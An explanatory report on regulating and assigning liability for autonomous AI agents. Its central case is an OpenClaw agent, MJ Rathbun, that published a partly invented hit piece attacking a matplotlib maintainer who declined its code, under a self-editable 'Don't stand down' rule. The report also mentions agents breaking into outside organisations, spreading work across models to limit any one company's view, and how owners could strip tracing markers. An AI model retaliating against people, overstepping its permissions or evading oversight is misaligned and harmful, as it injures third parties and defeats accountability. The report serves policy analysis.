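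Model developers are the easiest for the EU to reach. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Aerdts notes that a model's autonomy and ability to work with other software can add to these risks. Developers who publish their model's weights are exempt from some paperwork, but they must still assess and reduce systemic risks.

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these developers since August 2026. It has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their own agents broke into outside organisations. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the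 incidents. If the Office gets developers to monitor more closely, the change would also affect self-hosted agents that use the developers' models through an API. The Office has no practical way to supervise the owners of those agents one by one.

### American and Chinese rules on models

US measures on frontier models before release don't cover OpenClaw, because it is a harness and doesn't contain a model. The main framework is voluntary and gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

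The government can still affect agents by cutting off a model. In June, Anthropic shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration put export controls on them (Masnick, 2026, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*). OpenClaw owners who used Fable 5 lost the model but could connect another. According to Lawfare, access returned on 1 July.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 mention agents, but they exempt technology already public through open-source releases and offer simplified licensing for other open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese versions of OpenClaw whose code is already public would therefore stay available abroad. The draft regulates exports, so it also wouldn't stop anyone in China from running an agent.

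### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it. Matplotlib required a human who could take responsibility for each contribution, and Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners who wanted to learn. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

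The post, about 1,100 words long, combined public information about Shambaugh's work with invented details and portrayed him as an insecure man protecting his territory. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute with quotes Shambaugh never said. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica later admitted AI had fabricated them.

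The agent's owner came forward six days later but stayed anonymous. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh quotes the owner, who described the project as a social experiment and said the agent ran on OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine, with its own accounts. It switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. The owner had told it to blog often and manage its own scheduled tasks. When it reported comments on its code, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

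By this account, the owner neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the owner told it only to "act more professional", then left it running for days. The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the rule "Don't stand down", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the owner couldn't say when some of the lines had been added.

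Shambaugh personally estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person only pretended to be an agent. The best evidence that the agent acted without direction is its activity record, which shows that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But an owner could have sent it an instruction during that time, and nobody outside has seen the full logs.

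The sandbox and separate accounts are much like what IMDA recommends. They protected the owner's files but not Shambaugh, and the separate accounts made the owner harder to identify. Security advice for owners mostly reduces the risk to owners, so it can't replace rules about harm to others.

### Who would be liable

If Shambaugh sued for defamation in the United States, he would have to show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault, and damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. Publication would be easy to prove, but falsity would be harder because American law generally protects opinions, and much of the post was about his supposed motives. The invented details would be his best evidence. The damage would be hard to quantify, especially as many people sided with him.

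Fault is probably easiest to prove against the owner. A private plaintiff usually has to prove only negligence, and the owner had told the agent to publish without asking and then didn't check what it published. The case would be stronger if the owner had directed the attack. An agent isn't a legal person, so courts will look for a human or company behind it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who assign responsibility to whoever the agent acts for. California's AB 316 also prevents people who develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying that it acted autonomously.

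*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers the owner a possible defence. Under American law, a person who hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods, because the contractor chooses them, whereas an employer controls how employees work. Yao argues that someone who gives an agent a general goal resembles the person who hires a contractor, and that responsibility for a harmful method should often fall on the developer or deployer who left the agent unconstrained.

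The comparison is weaker for a self-hosted agent, because a victim can sue a human contractor but not an agent such as MJ Rathbun. The owner also chose the agent's models, accepted its rules and set its permissions, and so did much of the work that Yao assigns to a developer or deployer. Yao says the owner's liability in this case depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. The owner says they gave the agent nearly total autonomy.

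Yao would settle such disputes with a log of instructions, tool calls and approvals. If the log is missing or looks selective, the court could assume that a complete one would have counted against whoever controlled it. That would usually be the vendor for a vendor's agent, but the owner for OpenClaw. The owner would then have a good reason to keep complete logs, but could also alter them.

All of this depends on Shambaugh finding the owner. He said he had some clues about the owner's location and background but declined to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. A court could order GitHub to hand over account records, but American courts usually want evidence of a viable claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The records might contain only a disposable email address and the address of a rented server.

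A claim against OpenClaw's maintainers would probably fail. Shambaugh would have to show that they owed him a duty of care or that the harness was a defective product. American product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and the maintainers gave the software away. They could also point out that the agent's owner chose to let it publish unsupervised. The MIT licence disclaims liability too, but this is a lesser obstacle because Shambaugh never accepted it.

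Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would help someone in Shambaugh's position. It would require an agent to describe any high-risk act, such as publishing factual claims about someone, and get approval before doing it. An owner could relax the rule, but a general instruction to reply autonomously wouldn't cover defamation unless the system had given specific warnings or limited its permissions. A harness without such a check could count as defective, which would put pressure on the people best placed to change the defaults. It could also deter volunteers from publishing a harness, and anyone could remove the check from open-source code.

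The model developer would be the hardest to hold liable. The owner used several models, and it isn't publicly known which one wrote the post. Even if a developer's logs identified the model, the developer didn't give the agent its instructions or its blog. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked on their own websites, which might support a claim that the model lacked a reasonable safeguard. But the harness may have presented the task as an ordinary blog post about work, and courts haven't settled when a developer counts as the publisher of a model's output. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but Yao notes that it doesn't determine who pays for a harm like this.

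In Europe, Shambaugh might do slightly better against the owner, because he could add a data-protection claim to one for defamation. He would do no better against the harness maintainer, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the harm and probably doesn't cover the software. *The bot that bit back* (2026), an analysis from the Berlin research institute HIIG, counts OpenClaw agents as general-purpose models and suggests that the AI Act's duties for such models could apply. But OpenClaw is a harness, so those duties would fall on whoever developed the model. They are also owed to the regulator, and wouldn't by themselves get Shambaugh compensation.

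### Registering agents or tracing them

Matplotlib's rule that a human must take responsibility for each contribution is a small-scale version of agent registration. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares six open-source projects and finds that only matplotlib and LLVM, a project for programming tools, explicitly address autonomous agents. The other four hold "the contributor" responsible but don't explain what happens if there is no human contributor. After the MJ Rathbun incident, someone proposed amending the policy of SymPy, a mathematics program, but the project closed the proposal without adopting it.

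A government could go further and require every owner to register and every agent to carry an identifier that can be traced to a person. People harmed by an agent would then know whom to contact, and a regulator could tell owners about a dangerous flaw. Websites could also give registered agents better access, which would give honest owners a reason to register.

Careless owners wouldn't bother to register their agents, and malicious ones would refuse or give false details. Number plates work because a police officer can see when one is missing, but an unregistered agent can pass for a person using a browser. Owners can also delete the identifier from the harness's code. A register would therefore mostly list the owners least likely to cause trouble, and a leak would reveal who has an agent with access to their accounts.

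The objection is stronger for malicious owners than for careless ones. A hosting company that installs OpenClaw with one click could also register the customer by default, and many careless owners would not change that setting. It might be better still to require registration only for agents that make payments. Banks already check who their customers are, so they could require a named person for each of these agents, and nobody would have to register an agent that only manages a calendar.

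Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose tracing an agent after it has caused harm, which requires no register. Their method uses the fact that most capable agents send what they read to a company that runs the model:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive marker, such as an unusual reference code, into something the agent will read.
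3. The agent reads it, and the harness sends the text to the model company as part of a prompt.
4. The authorised body gives the company the marker and a narrow time window.
5. The company searches its logs and finds the account that sent the marker.

GitHub could have tried this on MJ Rathbun by putting a code in a comment on its rejected contribution. Because the owner used several models, GitHub would have had to ask several companies, but a single match could have identified an account.

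In Chocron and colleagues' tests, simple codes worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. A malicious owner could add software that rewrites incoming text and removes odd strings, so the researchers also hide a signal in the meaning of the text, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone. Removing this signal would also remove information the agent needs for its task. The researchers report that it held up against attempts to evade it.

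Tracing works much better than registration for careless owners because it doesn't require them to do anything. But the model company has to keep searchable logs, which zero retention prevents. OpenRouter doesn't store prompts by default, so wider tracing would mean storing more of everyone's private text. It could also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The proposal would limit tracing requests to authorised bodies and keep records for audit, but this would do little to protect a government's critics if that government is an authorised body and wants to find them.

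The method does not cover fully local setups, because no company receives the prompts. Investigators would have to rely on the traces that any anonymous internet user leaves, such as the account that published the post, the address it connected from and any payment for a server.
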